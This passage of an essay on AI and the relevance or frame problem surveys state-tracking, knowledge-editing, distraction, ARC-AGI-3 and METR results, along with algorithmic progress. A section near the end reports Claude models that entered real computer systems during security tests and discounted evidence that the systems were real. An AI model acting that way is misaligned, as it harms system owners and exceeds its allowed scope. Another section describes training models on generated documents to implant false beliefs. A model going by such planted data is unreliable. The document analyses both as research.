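The effect of each swap depends on where the earlier ones left things. The obvious method is to go through the swaps in order, which takes as many steps as there are swaps. A network can take fewer steps by working in parallel, combining the first two swaps into one rearrangement while it combines the next two, and then repeatedly combining the results in pairs. Eight swaps take three rounds, and 1,024 take ten. But the number of rounds still grows with the list, while the number of layers is fixed, so some lists are too long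 for this method. Theorists have proved that no fixed number of layers is enough for every list when there are at least five boxes, given a widely held assumption about the limits of parallel computation.

Writing out the intermediate steps removes this limit. A language model runs through all its layers again for every token it writes, and each run can use the text already written. If the model writes down the contents of the boxes after each swap, it only has to apply one swap at a time. *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?* (Tang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes this as moving computation out of the layers and into the text.

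In *WMIP*, Hou, Jiang and colleagues (2026) tested 18 models to measure how much writing out the steps matters. They either asked for just a number, with almost no room to write, or told the model to think step by step. In one question, Leo has 15 points, James 18 and Carol 15. Carol gives Leo 2 points, Leo loses 2, and then he loses 3 more. The model has to say how many points Leo has now, which is 12.

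With three to seven changes, the models got 31.7% right without written steps and 88.0% with them. Twelve of the 18 answered all 60 questions correctly with written steps. GPT-5.2, with its reasoning mode switched off, did best without written steps, getting 56 right. But from 50 changes onwards, no model got more than 10% right without written steps. Some scores were low only because answers ran over the length limit, as every answer from Claude Sonnet 4.5 did on the longer lists. At 100 changes, though, 326 of the 360 answers were properly formatted numbers that were wrong.

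These failures came from what the models had learned to do in a single pass, not from the theoretical limit. Leo's total is his starting score plus his gains and losses, which can be added in any order, so a network could add them in parallel. The models failed long before the task became too long for their number of layers.

One of the controls tests the logical frame problem directly. Hou and colleagues redirected the changes to other people, so the score in question never changed and the model only had to repeat a number from the start of the prompt. When the question was about one person, nine of the models gave 95 properly formatted answers in total, and 86 were wrong. Most of the nine were small models, and GPT-5.2 made no mistakes on this control.

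Tang and colleagues studied how some older models keep track of objects in boxes. They expected that a model might update a picture of all the boxes as it read. If so, a simple classifier should be able to predict the location of every object from the network's activity at the end of the text. In CodeLlama-13B, its accuracy was less than 30% for the objects in the story. A classifier that predicted only whether an object was in the box in question was close to 90% accurate. So the model collected the facts about a box all at once, when it reached the question about that box.

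This seems efficient, because a model that stores no running picture has nothing to copy from one step to the next. But when an object left a box, the models marked it as removed without properly recording which box it had left. This shortcut always worked on the original test questions, because each object was in only one box. Tang and colleagues then wrote questions where it wouldn't work. In one, the hat is in box 3, and someone tries to remove a hat from box 0, which doesn't contain one. The hat in box 3 should stay there, but it disappeared from CodeLlama's answer 84% of the time and from the larger Llama-3.1-70B's answer 49% of the time. When the researchers erased the removal mark from the network's activity, the hat came back in 66% of CodeLlama's failures.

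The models made this frame error because they had learned a rule about what changes that was true of ordinary examples but false in general, much like a frame axiom that holds only in some circumstances. These models are old, and more capable ones may have learned a better rule.

Models also often make the opposite mistake in long texts. *Agent Memory as Rate-Limited Filtering* (2026) finds that accuracy falls steadily as a text keeps replacing one value with another, and that most of the wrong answers are values the text has already replaced. It also finds that beyond a certain length, which depends on the model, keeping an explicit record of the current state works better than having the model reread the whole history. This supports Marcus's case for explicit records, although an ordinary file that the model updates may be enough.

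### Changing one stored fact

In all these tests, the facts are in the prompt. Researchers have also tried to change individual facts stored in a model's weights, which they call knowledge editing. They can use it to test belief revision, because changing one fact should change some others and leave the rest as they were.

*The Anatomy of an Edit* (2026) illustrates this with the musician Prince. Suppose researchers edit a model so that it names a different person as his sibling. The model should then give that person's profession when asked what Prince's sibling does. It should also name that person when asked for the sibling of the founder of Paisley Park Records, who was Prince. But its answer about Prince's mother should stay the same.

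The early methods, such as ROME and MEMIT, found the layers where a fact seemed to be stored and altered some of their weights. They could change the answer to the original question, but often left its consequences as they were. Huang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Ripple Effects in Knowledge Editing through Pressure-Aware Joint Neighborhood Optimization*, measured both sides of the problem:

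- Positive ripple rate = related facts that changed correctly ÷ related facts that should have changed
- Negative ripple rate = facts that the edit spoiled ÷ facts that should have stayed the same

Five editing methods tested on GPT-J, a model from 2021, updated on average about 62.5% of the other facts that an edit should have changed, or five out of eight. They corrupted nearby facts about as often, at an average rate of 64.7%. On the RippleEdits benchmark, the paper's own editing method improved the scores for spreading a change and for preserving other facts by at least 7%.

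A poor result here may reflect the editing method more than the model, since people don't learn new facts by having a few connections in the brain altered. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) compared this kind of editing with something closer to ordinary learning. They had a language model write 40,000 documents, such as news articles and textbooks, as if a false claim were true. They then trained Llama 3.3 70B on these documents and the same number of ordinary web pages. One claim was that people usually bake cakes at 450°F instead of 350°F.

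They then gave the model tasks that depended on the claim but didn't mention it, such as writing code for a smart oven, drafting safety rules for a commercial bakery or estimating the bakery's maintenance budget. After training on the documents, the model often used the false temperature, and it defended the claim when a second model argued against it. Editing the weights directly worked badly on these tests. Putting the claim in the prompt worked well for the practical tasks, but the model often gave up the claim when challenged.

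So a model can carry one change through to distant consequences if it learns the change from enough varied text. This training worked less well for claims that contradict basic knowledge. A model trained on the false claim that gravity follows an inverse cube law used that law to solve physics problems, and the law also affected its estimates of the chances of finding planets around other stars. But when the researchers showed the model a text that stated the law and asked what was wrong with it, the model could still identify the law as false, so the training had added the new claim without removing the earlier knowledge.

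Work from later in 2026 has found much the same limits. In *Shallow Beliefs*, Jose and Stastny (2026) conclude that training on such documents can reliably add new associations but has trouble replacing existing ones, with unpredictable effects on what the model learns afterwards. *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026) describes a way to train models to take facts in the prompt more seriously. This worked better than simply stating the facts, but the models still gave up those facts under repeated pushback. *Pre-training interventions, ex post facto* (2026) lists damage to a model's abilities and to the consistency of its preferences among the known side effects of document training. *CRANE* (2026) adds that directly editing models that reason about images and text can fail in ways that the usual scores miss, because those scores measure only the answer, not the reasoning.

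A model that drops a false claim under questioning hasn't necessarily revised its beliefs badly, since resisting a false claim is often the right response. It is also hard to say what a perfect revision would be. *Fundamental Problems With Model Editing* (2024) takes an ideally rational reasoner as its standard and lists 12 open problems, beginning with how to define the task. Slocum and colleagues ask whether a year on Earth would have a different length if gravity followed an inverse cube law, or whether something else would keep it the same. They deal with such questions by starting from a description, several paragraphs long, of a world where the false claim is true, which settles the most important consequences before the model learns anything.

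## Do today's models find what matters in open-ended situations?

The puzzles about crates and boxes state every fact that the answer depends on. To find out whether a model would do better than Dennett's first robot, researchers have to put the model in a situation where nobody has told it what matters, and see what it picks out.

Models should be judged against people, and people miss a lot. In *The Invisible Gorilla Strikes Again* (2013), Drew, Võ and Wolfe had 24 radiologists search lung scans for small growths called nodules. The last scan also contained a picture of a gorilla, 48 times the size of an average nodule. Twenty radiologists didn't notice it, although eye tracking showed that most of them had looked straight at it. A model fails by this standard only if it misses more than people do on the same job, or misses things that hardly anyone would.

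### Irrelevant details

The simplest test adds a useless fact to a problem that a model can already solve. Shi, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Can Be Easily Distracted by Irrelevant Context*, did this to 100 school arithmetic problems. One problem asks how much money Lucy has if she starts with $65 in the bank, deposits $15 and withdraws $4. The researchers added that Maria's monthly rent is $10. With ordinary prompts, the models of the time could solve no more than 18% of the problems they had got right before consistently across the different kinds of useless sentence. Telling the model to ignore irrelevant information helped.

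Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues at Apple made the distraction more tempting in *GSM-Symbolic* (2024). In one problem, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday, and twice as many on Sunday as on Friday, but five of Sunday's kiwis are a bit smaller than average. The correct total is 190, but several models subtracted the five small ones and answered 185. Irrelevant details like this cut the accuracy of the worst-affected model by about 65 percentage points. GPT-4o lost 32 points, and o1-preview, an early model trained to reason in writing, lost 17.5.

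Children make similar mistakes. Around 1980, mathematics teachers in Grenoble told young pupils that a ship was carrying 26 sheep and 10 goats, and asked how old the captain was. Most pupils used the numbers to work out an age. They had learned that school problems contain exactly the numbers needed to solve them, and the models had probably learned this from similar problems.

Training models to reason has made irrelevant remarks less likely to mislead them, but it hasn't eliminated the problem. In *Cats Confuse Reasoning LLM*, Rajeev, Ramamurthy and colleagues (2025) found that when they added to a mathematics problem the remark that cats sleep for most of their lives, a model became more than twice as likely to get the problem wrong. The models made few mistakes without the remark, so most answers were still right. The researchers had searched for sentences with this effect, so a remark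 chosen at random would probably cause fewer errors.

These tests measure whether a model ignores irrelevant details, which is only half of the relevance problem. A model that ignored every odd detail would do very well on the kiwi problem but would also ignore the bomb. *NoLiMa* (2025), by Modarressi, Deilamsalehy and colleagues, comes closer to testing whether a model notices relevant details. It hides a sentence, such as one saying that Yuki lives next to the Semper Opera House, in a long text and asks which character has been to Dresden. The sentence and the question share no important words, so a model can find the sentence only by knowing that the opera house is in Dresden. GPT-4o got 99.3% right in short texts and 69.7% in texts of 32,000 tokens. At that length, most of the other models fell to less than half of their score on short texts.

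Few people could hold 32,000 tokens in mind either, but a person who knew Dresden and had read the question first would probably notice the mention of the opera house. The result also fits how attention is computed, since a relevant word loses weight as the number of irrelevant words grows.

None of these tests includes the leading models of late 2026, but the results for earlier models partly support both sides. Within two years, models became much harder to distract without anyone giving them rules about which details to ignore, as those who favour learning would expect. But their remaining mistakes were ones a person with the same mathematical ability wouldn't make, which is Sutskever's complaint about generalisation.

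### Games without instructions

ARC-AGI-3, the third test in the series that François Chollet began, consists of small turn-based games without instructions. Word problems state the question, but here the player has to find out what counts as winning, as well as what the controls do and which objects matter, and then plan a way to win.

One game, tu93, is a maze with guards and moving patrols. A newcomer doesn't know that it's a maze or that the patrols are dangerous. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that Astra, when it could also write and run code, began with a program for finding a way through the maze. It then added a program with rules for combat, one that modelled the patrols, and one that compared its predictions with what happened on the screen.

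The last program bears directly on the relevance problem. A system can't list everything it has left out of its picture of a situation, but it can notice when a prediction fails. If a wall it expected to pass blocks the way, some feature it was ignoring must matter, and it can look for it. This only works when mistakes do little harm, unlike in Dennett's story, where the first failed prediction is the explosion.

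The scoring compares the number of moves a system needs with the number a person needs. As The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* explains, only actions that change the state of the game count, and the test squares the ratio:

score = (human actions ÷ AI actions)²

If a person needs 20 moves for a level, a system that needs 40 scores 25%, and one that needs 200 scores 1%. At launch, the human baseline was the number of moves taken by the second-best of ten first-time players. ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the test, later found a problem with this baseline, described in *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3*. In at least one game, an unlucky early choice could put the smallest number of moves out of reach however well someone played afterwards, and with a very strict baseline, that bad luck led to a low score.

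The baseline is now the median number of moves among people who completed the level. About 500 members of the public took part in the tests, and the foundation didn't select them for skill at puzzles. Because the median leaves out anyone who gave up on a level, a system that matches it does somewhat better than a typical person who tries the level.

When ARC-AGI-3 launched earlier in 2026, top AI models scored below 1%. Particle.news' *ARC-AGI-3 Launch Exposes Sharp Gap Between Humans and Top AI Models* ranks Gemini 3.1 Pro highest at 0.37%, with GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 both at about a quarter of a percent and Grok-4.20 scoring nothing. But Buntz (2026), in *GPT-6 Astra scores 62.7% on interactive reasoning benchmark*, gives Opus 4.6 a score of 0.50%. The next generation also scored below 1%, with the foundation reporting 0.43% for GPT-5.5 and 0.18% for Opus 4.7 in *Analyzing GPT-5.5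 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*.

GPT-6 Astra then scored 62.7% in one set-up and 99.9% in another. The more lenient baseline explains very little of this increase. Even if it allowed twice as many moves as the old one, a score would only quadruple, because the ratio is squared, so 0.5% would become 2%.

The difference between the two set-ups matters more. In the standard one, which is the same for every company's models, Astra carries forward only the notes it has chosen to write. In the other, OpenAI's own software also preserves the model's hidden reasoning from one request to the next and condenses the history when it gets long. ARC Prize ran both at several levels of reasoning effort:

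| Reasoning effort | Only the notes it chose to keep | Hidden reasoning preserved |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

OpenAI wrote that Astra "saturates" the test and quoted the 99.9% figure. That is arguably the better figure for comparing Astra with people, because the human players kept their train of thought between moves even without a notepad.

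The lower figure is more informative about relevance, because a model that keeps only its notes has to judge early in a game what it will need to know later. The standard set-up provides everything needed to solve each game, but Astra still lost more than a third of the available points there. Some of that loss may come from having to redo its reasoning rather than from noting down the wrong things, and the scores can't separate the two. More reasoning effort helped a great deal in this set-up, although, oddly, low effort did worse than none. When the hidden reasoning was preserved, more effort made almost no difference.

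With its reasoning preserved and effort at maximum, Astra used fewer moves than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and about half as many moves per level on average. The foundation's staff had expected that even an AI that could win the games would need far more exploration than a person. They now report that once a leading model figures out how a game works, it generally plays about as efficiently as people do.

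However, the score counts moves but not thinking, so a system that went through thousands of possibilities between moves wouldn't lose any points for it. Fodor's argument was about the amount of thinking such a search takes. The 99.9% run cost about $19,000, whereas ARC Prize paid its human players roughly $13 for each game they attempted, plus $5 for each one they completed. We can't tell from these figures what the $19,000 was spent on, but they are a reason not to conclude that Astra finds what matters as efficiently as people do.

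Astra's notes are some of the best evidence on this question. In one game it wrote "Turn 5: P=(24,20), empty, facing west", which records the turn, the player's position, whether the player is carrying anything, and which way the player is facing. In McCarthy's terms these are fluents. Reiter's method needed a person to choose them, whereas Astra chose them itself while playing an unfamiliar game.

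That counts against the claim that somebody must always supply the vocabulary first. It also weakens Dreyfus's case, since a program without a body or human needs learned which features of a new situation mattered. Dreyfus could object that these are still micro-worlds, and they are. But in the micro-worlds he criticised, programmers told the machine which features mattered, and ARC-AGI-3 omits that information by design.

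The games have little bearing on Fodor's argument. ARC Prize describes them as tightly bounded, with fixed rules and definite goals, and designed them to need no language or general knowledge, so the player never has to recall anything like the price of lemons. Before launching the test, ARC Prize wrote of the gap between human and AI performance on such games that "as long as that gap remains, we do not have AGI". But at launch it also said that saturating the test wouldn't prove that a system was AGI.

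### Long tasks

Work that takes a person several days gives a model many more chances to overlook something. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, measures how difficult a task a model can complete by how long the task takes a human expert. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the method. Skilled contractors attempt each task, and the researchers record how long the successful attempts take. For each model they then fit a curve that relates its chance of success to the human time. In its simplest form the curve is

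P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)ᵇ)

where t is the time the task takes a person, b sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer, and h is the model's time horizon. When t equals h, the model succeeds half the time. If b were 1, a model with a horizon of 27 hours would succeed 80% of the time on tasks of just under seven hours. The horizon measures how hard the task is. The model itself usually finishes several times faster than the person.

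*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that the best public models now reach up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers. The figure was about an hour in March 2025 and has been doubling roughly every 3.6 months.

The 27-hour estimate is less certain than it looks. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (2026), ErnestScribbler found that accounting for uncertainty in the human times changed the doubling time by less than 10%. But a systematic error as large as the differences between individual testers would shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 either way, so the true figure could be anywhere from about 12 hours to 62. Difficulty also doesn't rise evenly with task length. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026), Fithian analysed 228 tasks and 26 models and found that tasks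 of 2 to 30 minutes are nearly equally hard for AI. Getting from a horizon of 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than getting from 30 minutes to 5 hours.

Even a 12-hour task requires a model to find a good deal that nobody points out to it. METR's typical long task is something like debugging a complex system, where each repair exposes a new fault that makes sense only in light of earlier attempts. Doing this requires guessing which few lines, out of perhaps thousands, could be causing the trouble. A model would get nowhere if it couldn't tell relevant facts from irrelevant ones, or if, like R1D1, it tried to examine every possible effect of every line.

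METR acknowledges that its tasks leave out a lot. They come mostly from software, machine learning and cybersecurity. They are self-contained and clearly specified, and a computer can score nearly all of them. Whoever wrote the task has decided what the problem is and gathered the relevant materials before a model sees it. Most jobs don't begin with that work done, and they depend on past conversations, unwritten knowledge and what a particular customer wanted. METR therefore compares a horizon to the work of a new employee or an outside contractor, who lacks this context. It has found that models do worse on messier tasks, and that their results drop substantially when people judge the work as a whole instead of relying on automatic checks.

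In *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (November 2026), OpenAI used records of its own research to estimate that in October its agents completed, without help, 46% of the research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. Success rates ranged from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing the code that serves models to users.

A success rate near one half on tasks of a few hours falls far short of a 27-hour horizon. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, calculated that at 80% reliability, horizons projected from benchmarks were 33 times as long as those OpenAI observed internally, and 41 times as long as Google's. His benchmark figures are converted from a different index of capability, so the exact ratios are uncertain. Part of the gap also has causes other than failing to find what matters. An agent can fail because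 it lacks access to a system or because a colleague never wrote something down, and a human contractor would have failed for the same reasons. But if a model does much better at a task after someone else has worked out what is relevant to it, the model still can't do some of that work itself.

METR also tried tasks that consist mainly of that sorting. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises reporting by MIT Technology Review, describes two of them. In one, models had to design new evaluations of AI, and METR's staff didn't consider any of the designs useful. In the other, models graded philosophical arguments and did worse than people. Designing a good evaluation requires thinking of what could make its results misleading, and no list of such things exists. METR rated newer models such as Opus 5.5 "borderline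 above the bar" for this work, whereas models from a year earlier were clearly below it. This rating is hard to reconcile with the finding that none of the designs was useful, unless the bar is low.

The pattern fits the learning view, but it also shows a limit. Developers can reward a model for writing a program that passes its tests, and models have become very good at finding what matters in programs. Rewarding a good choice of research direction is much harder, because the result may take years and people disagree about it. So training seems to teach models what matters in situations where somebody can check the outcome. Hassabis and Sutskever can fairly argue that other situations may require a new idea. But given the current rate of improvement, it would be rash to assume that present methods will never handle them.

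### Distant connections in mathematics

Fodor was most impressed by how a scientist solves a problem with an idea from a subject that nobody had thought was related, and none of these tests measures that. He regarded analogy as the purest case of isotropy. Mathematics is a good place to look for it, since a proof often depends on combining results for the first time, and others can check whether the combination works.

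A recent example concerns the cheapest way to connect a network. Suppose engineers want to link a thousand towns by cable and have a price for every possible link. The cheapest set of links that connects all the towns is called a minimum spanning tree. The engineers can find it easily by sorting the links by price and going through them from the cheapest up, keeping each one unless it would close a loop. With a million links, the sorting alone takes about 20 million comparisons.

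Computer scientists wanted to know whether an algorithm could avoid sorting and finish in linear time, meaning time proportional to the number of links. In 1995 Karger, Klein and Tarjan did this with a method that makes random choices. In 2000 Bernard Chazelle came extremely close to linear time without random choices. On 23 November 2026, Sanjeev Khanna, Aaron Putterman and Junkai Song reached it with a deterministic algorithm.

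The main ideas came from OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra. In *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (2026), the computer scientist Scott Aaronson quotes the three researchers as saying that these ideas were "entirely generated by AI", with "minimal human intellectual intervention". The researchers verified, simplified and clarified the result.

By the human standard, the model succeeded at finding what matters. Specialists who knew the literature well had worked on the problem for decades without finding the useful combination of ideas. The model had to pick that combination out of everything it had learned about algorithms, without a list of candidates. If Fodor's argument were that no computation can do this, the algorithm would be a counterexample.

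Several things limit what the case shows, however. People chose the problem and stated it precisely. The ideas may all have come from neighbouring parts of computer science, in which case the connection was hard to see but not distant in Fodor's sense. A proof also allows any number of attempts, so a model can follow a hundred connections that lead nowhere without harm, much as Dietrich and Fields imagined a mind comparing ideas almost indiscriminately. Fodor wanted to explain how people find the right belief reasonably quickly in ordinary life, and one successful proof doesn't show how many attempts failed.

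The algorithm counts against the claim that models can judge what is relevant only in situations close to their training data. The ideas it builds on may have been in that data, but nearly every proof by a human mathematician also builds on known ideas.

### Discounting what is in plain view

The same kind of system can fail at something that looks far easier. Anthropic reported in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026) that some of its Claude models had entered real computer systems during security tests. Their instructions described the systems as simulated, and when the models came across evidence that they were real, they discounted it and carried on with the task.

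These models also failed to judge relevance, but in a different way from R1. The robot never considered the bomb, while these models had the decisive fact and gave it too little weight. One possible reason is that models are trained on many simulated tasks, so an assurance that a task is simulated has nearly always been right. If so, the models had learned a shortcut that works in ordinary cases, like the one that made the hat vanish from box 3, and it failed in this unusual one.

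People do this too. Someone who has just heard that the fire alarm is a drill may well explain away a faint smell of smoke. The radiologists missed the gorilla even when they looked straight at it. But a careful professional who might be breaking into a stranger's computer would normally stop and check, because wrongly continuing would do much more harm than wrongly stopping. Anthropic judged that the models had pursued their tasks recklessly, and called the behaviour misaligned. On that reading, the models could see what the evidence meant but gave it too little weight against finishing the job.

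Of all the results here, this one best supports those who connect relevance with having something at stake. De Sousa and Seager thought that fear keeps attention on danger, and Jaeger and colleagues thought that things matter to an organism because it can die. The models had no such reason to stop. But developers can train a model to treat signs of real harm as a reason to check, so it doesn't follow that only a living thing could do better. A handful of incidents also doesn't establish a failure rate, so we can't compare the models with human testers given the same false assurance.

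## Must a capable machine wait for a theory?

Today's models often find what is relevant but sometimes miss it badly, and nobody can explain in general terms how they do either. Sceptics often conflate the claim that we lack an explanation of how a mind or machine finds what is relevant with the claim that we can't build a machine that finds it. Fodor moved from the first claim to the second when he argued that AI couldn't succeed until somebody had solved the frame problem.

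That step assumes that people can build only what they can explain. This is nearly true in symbolic AI, where programmers must know the rules for what matters before they can write them down. But shepherds bred good sheepdogs for centuries before anyone knew about genes. A good sheepdog notices the one ewe that is about to bolt and ignores the rest of the hillside. No breeder could have explained how the dog's brain does that, but breeders only had to notice which dogs worked better and breed from those.

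Training a network is similar. The developers need a way to change the network and a score that goes up when a change helps, and they can have both without knowing why the result works. So the premise is false as it stands, but a weaker version holds: builders without a theory must be able to recognise partial success.

### Steam engines and reactors

Thomas Newcomen built an engine in 1712 that pumped water out of an English coal mine. Steam filled a cylinder, a spray of cold water condensed it, and air pressure pushed the piston down. In the 1760s James Watt realised that heating and cooling the same cylinder at every stroke wasted most of the steam, so he condensed it in a separate vessel. Sadi Carnot didn't publish the first general theory of heat engines until 1824, and physicists took until about 1850 to give it a sound basis. By then steam engines were driving mills, ships and railways.

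Engineers could get that far because they could improve engines in small, measurable steps. A slightly better engine raised slightly more water per bushel of coal, and Cornish mines published those figures every month so that engineers could compare designs. Engineers did know some science, since Newcomen's engine relied on air pressure, which people had studied in the previous century, but they had no theory of how heat becomes work.

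For nuclear reactors, by contrast, the theory came before the machine. Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann discovered fission by accident in December 1938, and within weeks Lise Meitner and Otto Frisch had explained that uranium nuclei were splitting. Physicists saw that the neutrons released might split more nuclei. Whether this chain reaction continues depends on k, the average number of new fissions that each fission causes. One fission leads to kᵍ fissions after g generations. If k is 0.95, the reaction has practically died out after 100 generations, and if k is 1.05, there are about 130 fissions in the hundredth generation alone.

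A pile of uranium and graphite that is a little too small produces almost no power, so someone working by trial and error would have seen little sign that they were halfway there. Enrico Fermi's group knew to measure the neutrons in small test piles. They calculated how large a working pile had to be and started it in Chicago in December 1942.

AI has developed much more like the steam engine. A network that predicts text slightly better gets a slightly lower loss, and even a mediocre model answers some questions correctly. Pachocki (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, writes in *Perplexity and Intelligence* that developers' various techniques mostly harness intelligence that comes from "a much simpler and less interpretable process", namely training a network to predict a very large body of data.

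The comparison with steam is weaker for abilities that are hard to score. For example, nobody can quickly tell whether one choice of research direction was slightly better than another. If some part of general intelligence also needs several new components that are useless on their own, developers could be like someone trying to build a reactor by trial and error. Judging relevance doesn't seem to be like that so far, since models gradually became harder to distract as developers improved them.

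### How researchers measure better methods

Building a capable machine might require a new method even if it doesn't require a theory. One way to judge how likely this is would be to compare how much past progress came from new methods with how much came from scaling.

The usual measure is how far a new method reduces the computing power needed to reach a fixed level of performance. If the old method needs an amount C and the new one needs C′, then

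gain = C ÷ C′

Magic's *>10x More Efficient Pretraining* (2026) reports that the company matched DeepSeek V4 Pro Base, a leading open model, with about a fiftieth of the computing power. The reduction was 45-fold for predicting research papers and 127-fold for mathematical reasoning, so the figure depends on the test even for one pair of models.

In *Algorithmic progress in language models*, Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024) used data on hundreds of past models to make the best-known early estimate of this progress. They found that the efficiency of methods doubled every eight months, growing about 22,000-fold between 2012 and 2023. Developers also increased the computing power they used about ten-million-fold. That amounts to roughly four tenfold gains from better methods and seven from scaling.

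Nobody observes this kind of progress directly. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) explains that researchers usually estimate it as the improvement that extra computing power doesn't account for. Economists estimate technological progress in a similar way, as the growth that extra workers and machines don't explain. We can't learn from such an estimate which ideas produced the improvement, or how many there were.

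Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, tried to find the ideas behind that progress by swapping newer parts of a small modern transformer for older ones and measuring how much more computing power it then needed. Most swaps less than doubled the computing power needed. Together, all the changes they tested, including the move from the earlier LSTM networks to transformers, reduced it by a factor of only 7.9 at this size. Multiplying the separate gains gives 21.7, so the improvements partly overlap.

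They then trained both kinds of network at several sizes, and the gap between them widened. To reach a modest loss, the LSTM needed 7.9 times as much computing power as the transformer, but to reach a lower one it needed 29 times as much. Extending these trends to the computing budgets of notable models in 2023 gave the following gains, which multiply together:

| Change | Estimated gain at 2023 budgets |
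|---|---|
| From LSTMs to early transformers | 352 |
| Better division of computing power between network size and training data | 3.7 |
| All the other changes they included | 2.6 |
| Total | about 3,360 |

The first two changes make up 88% of the total on a logarithmic scale, and both help mainly at large scale. Ho and colleagues had considered whether new methods might help more as models grow, but the effect appeared negligible in their data, so they left it out of their main model.

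The estimate of 352 is shaky. The largest transformer in these experiments had 29 million weights, thousands of times fewer than the leading models of 2023, and extrapolating that far turns a small error in the slope into a large error in the estimate. The total also falls short of 22,000 by a factor of 6.5, and the gap may reflect better data or many small improvements that nobody tested.

If Gundlach and colleagues are roughly right, though, scaling and ideas are hard to separate. The transformer was a new method, but most of its measured value came from making it bigger. Notable models' computing budgets were growing about 4.1-fold a year, so a 352-fold gain equals about four years of scaling. LSTMs might have reached the same loss some years later if money and chips had remained available, although they would have fallen further behind as models grew.

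The measured rate of progress also depends on the baseline. Gundlach and colleagues imagine a company that has no new ideas but builds ever larger models using mixture-of-experts, a design that runs only part of the network for each token. Its methods seem to improve by 63% a year when compared with LSTMs, but show no improvement when compared with ordinary transformers, because they stay twice as efficient at every size.

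Both sides can use these results. Someone who expects scaling to be enough can say that it produced most of the gains people had credited to a steady stream of ideas. Someone waiting for a breakthrough can reply that one change of architecture accounts for 72% of the measured gain, and that the next jump may also need a new architecture. The second reading fits the experiments slightly better, but generalising from one transformer is risky.

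### Data and reinforcement learning

Gundlach and colleagues didn't test better training data, which matters a great deal for small models. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, combined a public model recipe from each year between 2019 and 2025 with a public collection of text from each year. They tested the models on fairly easy questions, mostly multiple-choice. Better data gave a gain of 12, and better model designs gave 3.7. Much of the improvement in data came from collecting more of the internet and filtering it well, which is valuable work but hardly the missing idea that Sutskever or LeCun has in mind.

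Patel and Han warn against concluding that model design hardly mattered. They think it mainly helped by making larger amounts of computing power usable, because it prevented problems such as unstable training and lack of memory. Their measure misses most of this, since it tracks how much computing power a model needs to reach a given performance. Data quality may also matter less for large models, which have room to absorb worse text.

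None of these figures covers reinforcement learning, the later stage of training that rewards a model for good answers. Its effect is easiest to see in models whose pretraining, the first stage, barely differed. In *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, Lorica (2026) compares OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3, which had about the same pretraining loss but capability scores of 127 and 149. Much of that gain came from reinforcement learning. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Mowshowitz (2026) finds little difference in pretraining between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart. He concludes that OpenAI's progress from 2023 to late 2025 came almost entirely from later training and the move to reasoning models.

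This is good evidence that at least one new method mattered a lot, though scaling accompanied it. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* finds that progress sped up when reasoning models arrived, but developers were also using much more reinforcement learning and letting models compute for longer before answering. A fourth measure, based on a coding test that allowed five attempts and no outside tools, showed no acceleration.

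The pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist adds in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* that OpenAI's and Anthropic's rates of progress each seem to have roughly doubled once, about a year apart. He suspects that both speedups came from large-scale training in reasoning, which Anthropic adopted later. If so, a single method explains both.

### The fall in loss since early 2026

Pretraining then started to improve quickly again. In November 2026 OpenAI published the losses of 13 models it had trained since GPT-3.5, measured on a fixed sample of its own code that it had kept out of training. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) calculated for METR that the loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, roughly seven times as fast. With natural logarithms, this means the typical probability a model gave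 to the correct next token used to rise by about 2% a year and now rises by about 17%.

Standard scaling laws would suggest a slowdown. In their simplest form, they say that

loss = E + a ÷ Cᵇ

where C is computing power, E is a floor that no amount of it can get below, and a and b are constants that researchers estimate from experiments. Gundlach and colleagues measured b at 0.093 for transformers, so each tenfold increase in computing power removes about 19% of the distance to the floor. A model that starts 1.0 above the floor gains 0.19 from the first tenfold increase, 0.16 from the second and 0.13 from the third. Developers who multiplied their computing power by the same amount every year, without changing anything else, would see smaller and smaller gains.

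So OpenAI did more than keep scaling the same recipe at the same pace. It could have found better methods, suddenly increased its computing power, or improved its training data. Any of these could produce the same curve.

gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, a post on the forum LessWrong, gives a fairly dull explanation that fits the dates. OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for about two years. Around March 2026 it trained a model that Greg Brockman described as two years of research coming to fruition at once. On this account, OpenAI fixed its problems with pretraining, applied the ordinary improvements that had built up in the meantime, and then caught up on scaling. The author doesn't claim to know that this is what happened, but thinks other explanations should have to beat it.

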